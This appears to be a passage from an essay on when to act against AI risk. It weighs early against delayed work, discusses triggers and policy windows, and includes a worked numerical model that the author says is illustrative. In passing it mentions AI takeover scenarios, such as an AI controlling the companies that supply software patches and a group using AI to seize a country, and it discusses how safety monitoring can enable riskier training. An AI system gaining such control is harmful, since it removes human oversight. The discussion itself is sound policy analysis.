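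They concede that governments have done little of this so far, and that early restrictions can give defenders time to prepare. Their argument is strongest for attacks that people can recover from. Patched hospital computers would help little against an AI system that controlled the companies supplying the patches. There may also be less time than they assume, according to critics. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project disputes six of the original essay's claims and expects a profound jump in AI capabilities, starting within two to ten years.

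### Early work that makes later work better

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord gives one main reason to delay work against existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. He calls this reason nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on a distant danger may find that it was the wrong danger or the wrong approach, or that other researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value it would have if done later.

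That would make k more than 10. Even if *a* is 1.2, the threshold doesn't pass 10 until the thirteenth period, so it could be worth postponing direct research for a long time in a self-reinforcing decline.

Ord thought other kinds of work were worth more if they came early. People heading in the wrong direction waste less effort if they change course sooner. Someone who learns a skill early has more years to use it, and money or supporters gained early have more time to multiply. He thought an hour spent recruiting people early might produce a hundred hours of work later. A movement that grows by 25% a year is about three times as large after five years, which is above the break-even rule's threshold of 2.5. But it can't keep growing at that rate once it has reached the people who are easiest to recruit, and Ord warned that rapid growth can change a movement's values or make it more likely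 to collapse.

He was less sure about work that has to happen in sequence. A builder can't put up the tenth floor before the ninth, however many workers there are. If safety research has many stages like this, extra money at the end won't make up for a late start.

Ord therefore favoured building skills, money and influence first, and leaving most direct research until later. He made exceptions for research that would attract other researchers or show whether a danger was real. But he relied on a survey in which the median expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040, and he expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. Twelve of those years have passed, so the same reasoning now supports doing more of the direct research. In a 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord agreed that work aimed at an early arrival of powerful AI has special advantages, including being more neglected,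 but he still wanted a balanced mix of work because nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive.

### Windows that close

Some opportunities to act disappear regardless of what people learn. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to do so much research that a century of technological progress could happen in under ten years. They ask which problems people could leave for AI to solve, such as drug discovery. If AI soon speeds up drug discovery enormously, extra searching by hand today will make little lasting difference.

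They would not put off work on problems that arrive before AI can help with them. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to take over a country, and could then control any better AI that came later. Other problems arrive later but need early action. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and these norms may limit how many drones they build in the 2030s. Treaties also take years to negotiate. Leaders stay in office for years, so people who want careful leaders in charge at a critical time have to start well before then.

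Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's future power to a one-in-five chance of all of it, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it would be very hard to make a promise to share credible. An agreement among AI researchers to refuse work at companies that cross certain lines seems more practical. Researchers have influence because companies compete to hire them, and they will lose most of it if AI learns to do their jobs.

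Kolt and colleagues make a related point about harms that spread. Governments can contain a disease by closing borders while it is rare, but the same closures may achieve little once it is widespread. If infections double every three days, 100 cases become 400 after six days and 800 after nine. Health workers who can trace 500 cases could contain the outbreak on the sixth day but not on the ninth. A drastic measure can therefore become harder to justify as evidence of the danger grows. This is a reason to act early and a warning to people who plan to act late, because a measure that would have worked two years ago may now have only drawbacks.

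### When safety measures make the failure worse

Acting early might also backfire. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety* (2025), a philosophy paper with the subtitle "A Climb to Armageddon?", imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so it could turn a few broken bones into a death. They apply the same reasoning to AI, using four premises:

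1. A serious safety failure is certain to happen. They suggest defining this as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety measures raise the power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make matters worse.

It follows that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. The three philosophers present this as a puzzle because the conclusion seems so implausible, but they think the argument is hard to answer.

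An optimist can reject the first premise by arguing that safety will improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that safety always depends on fallible people and equipment and has to be almost perfect, whereas a powerful system can do great damage without precision. Even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes get ahead, and these lapses would do more harm as AI became more powerful.

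Those are good reasons to doubt that safety will be perfect, but the argument holds only if failure is close to certain. Suppose that AI without safety measures fails at a power of 10, that safety measures delay the failure until it reaches 20, and that damage is proportional to power. If failure is certain, the measures double the damage. But if they also create a 60% chance of preventing the failure entirely, the expected damage falls from 10 to 8. If damage instead rises with the square of power, the measures reduce expected damage only if that chance is above 75%.

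Another reply is that people could limit the damage from a fall instead of preventing it, as a net under the climber would. Cappelen and colleagues answer that deaths are irreversible and that a net may encourage the climber to go higher. They concede that handles fixed to the rock could be worthwhile, because the handles would make climbing easier and also slow a fall.

A third group of replies is based on the point that later failures matter too. Suppose a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first successful attack much larger, but it is obviously right if the other two attacks will happen anyway. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, but reply that nobody can be sure the later AI disasters would happen, and that a good safety record might attract investment and make a catastrophe happen sooner.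 Some people also think a worse first failure would teach more, but people can learn something from much smaller ones. The incidents of 2026 changed how companies worked, even though they caused no reported deaths.

The third premise is the weakest. A reader objected on the LessWrong page for *AI Safety* that many people worried about AI mainly propose pausing it, which would be more like asking the climber to stay near the ground. *AI Safety* suggests that its argument might support a ban on some AI research or limits on hardware. The premise applies best to safeguards that let a company train or release a more powerful model than it otherwise would. OpenAI's improved monitoring may be an example, since the company resumed training once the monitoring was in place.

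Restrictions on access to models can have the same weakness if people rely on nothing else. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a single breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could defeat them. The damage would be greater if nobody had prepared for attacks.

### Four policies compared

A worked example can show how the choice of policy depends on *a*. The shortfall starts at 10, outside pressure is 2 per period, each unit of shortfall does one unit of harm per period, and the harm counts for ten periods. Each policy has the same budget:

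- Acting now removes 5 units immediately.
- Waiting removes 7.5 units after five periods, because people know more by then.
- Building capacity pays for training, tools and independent evaluators first, and removes 10 units after five periods.
- A trigger releases a prepared plan once the shortfall passes 15. The plan removes 6 units.

| Harm avoided | *a* = 0.8 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
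| Act now | 22 | 50 | 130 |
| Wait | 25 | 38 | 56 |
| Build capacity | 34 | 50 | 74 |
| Commit to a trigger | 0 | 42 | 99 |

When *a* is 0.8, the shortfall stays at 10 and the trigger never fires, so that policy prevents no harm but leaves most of the budget for other uses. The trigger fires after three periods when *a* is 1, and after two when *a* is 1.2.

I made up the amounts each policy removes, and different amounts would change the ranking. But the table shows that it is possible to choose a policy without being sure of *a*. If *a* is either 0.8 or 1.2, acting now beats building capacity when the chance of 1.2 is more than about one in six, because delay does much more harm when the decline is self-reinforcing. Building capacity would rank first in all three columns if it took two periods instead of five, so the case for preparing first depends heavily on how quickly it can be done.

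Lock-in also depends on how much of the shortfall people can remove each period. With *a* at 1.2 and outside pressure of 2, people who can remove at most 5 units per period lose control once the shortfall passes 15. A shortfall that starts at zero reaches 14.9 after five periods and 19.9 after six. If people could remove 8 units per period, they could contain a shortfall of up to 30, which it doesn't pass until the eighth period, so they would have two more periods to act.

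### Where to set a trigger

A trigger is a promise to do something if a particular event happens. It appeals to people who disagree about the danger, because those who think the event won't happen expect it to require almost nothing of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare waiting for certainty to buying home insurance when smoke is coming under the kitchen door. They suggest agreeing on a point that marks the start of very rapid progress, such as when AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. Otherwise, each advance may look too small to justify a response.

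Setting a trigger at the right level is hard because the response takes time. Suppose that a shortfall above 15 would be catastrophic, outside pressure is 2, and a response takes two periods to work. If *a* is 1.2, the trigger has to fire by the time the shortfall reaches 7.3, less than half the dangerous level. But if *a* is 0.8, the shortfall would also rise past 7.3, then level off harmlessly at 10. A trigger low enough to stop the self-reinforcing decline in the first case would therefore cause a false alarm in the second. Anyone who uses such a trigger has to accept that some responses will turn out to be unnecessary.

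The promise also has to last until it is needed. The AI companies' promises to pause were triggers of this kind, and Anthropic dropped its general one when keeping it became likely to be expensive. A trigger is more likely to hold if an outsider decides whether its condition has been met, and if the response starts automatically unless someone stops it. For example, a legislature could pass a licensing rule now that takes effect when independent tests show a certain capability. Existing rules are mostly vague about triggers. Kolt and colleagues compared four major frameworks from the United States, China and the European Union and found that all of them allowed for later changes, but none specified what information should prompt one. They point out that this can be an advantage, since rules that try to anticipate everything tend to miss something.

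### Preparing for a crisis

Sometimes a crisis triggers action. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why American governments suddenly take up ideas they have ignored for years. Drawing on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy, he concluded that three things usually develop separately: the problems that officials notice, the solutions that specialists work on, and the political mood. A big change becomes possible when all three come together, often after a disaster or an election. Kingdon called this a policy window.

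Policy windows close quickly because the public loses interest, officials leave, or politicians decide that they have dealt with the problem. Specialists rarely have time to develop a good solution after a window opens, so those who succeed have usually spent years refining a proposal and looking for a problem to attach it to.

So people can do useful work on a rule long before it has any chance of passing. They can draft it, find out what it would cost, and persuade the officials who would have to enforce it. Without that preparation, legislators have to improvise, as they did with the AI Kill Switch Act, which might not have covered the breach that prompted it.

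But a crisis favours whichever proposal is ready, even a bad one. The USA PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the attacks of September 2001 and included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had wanted for years. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a 2026 essay by a writer connected with OpenAI and Harvard, imagines a similar reaction to AI. After a terrorist attack that uses AI, the US government panics and bars the public from all new models. The most capable systems then exist only inside AI companies and national security agencies, where few outsiders can watch them. The essay argues that governments will make better policy if they think through their responses in advance.

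Politicians can also close a window by adopting a weak measure and declaring the problem solved. The White House Accord could have had that effect, but members of Congress were still proposing stronger bills in December, so the window that opened in July was still open.

Prepared proposals need upkeep as well. A rule drafted for chatbots in 2023 might not cover agents that break into other companies' computers. If the chance of a window is 20% a year, supporters will wait five years on average and have to keep the draft up to date throughout. A small team can do that, and it doesn't need to know whether *a* is above 1 before it starts.
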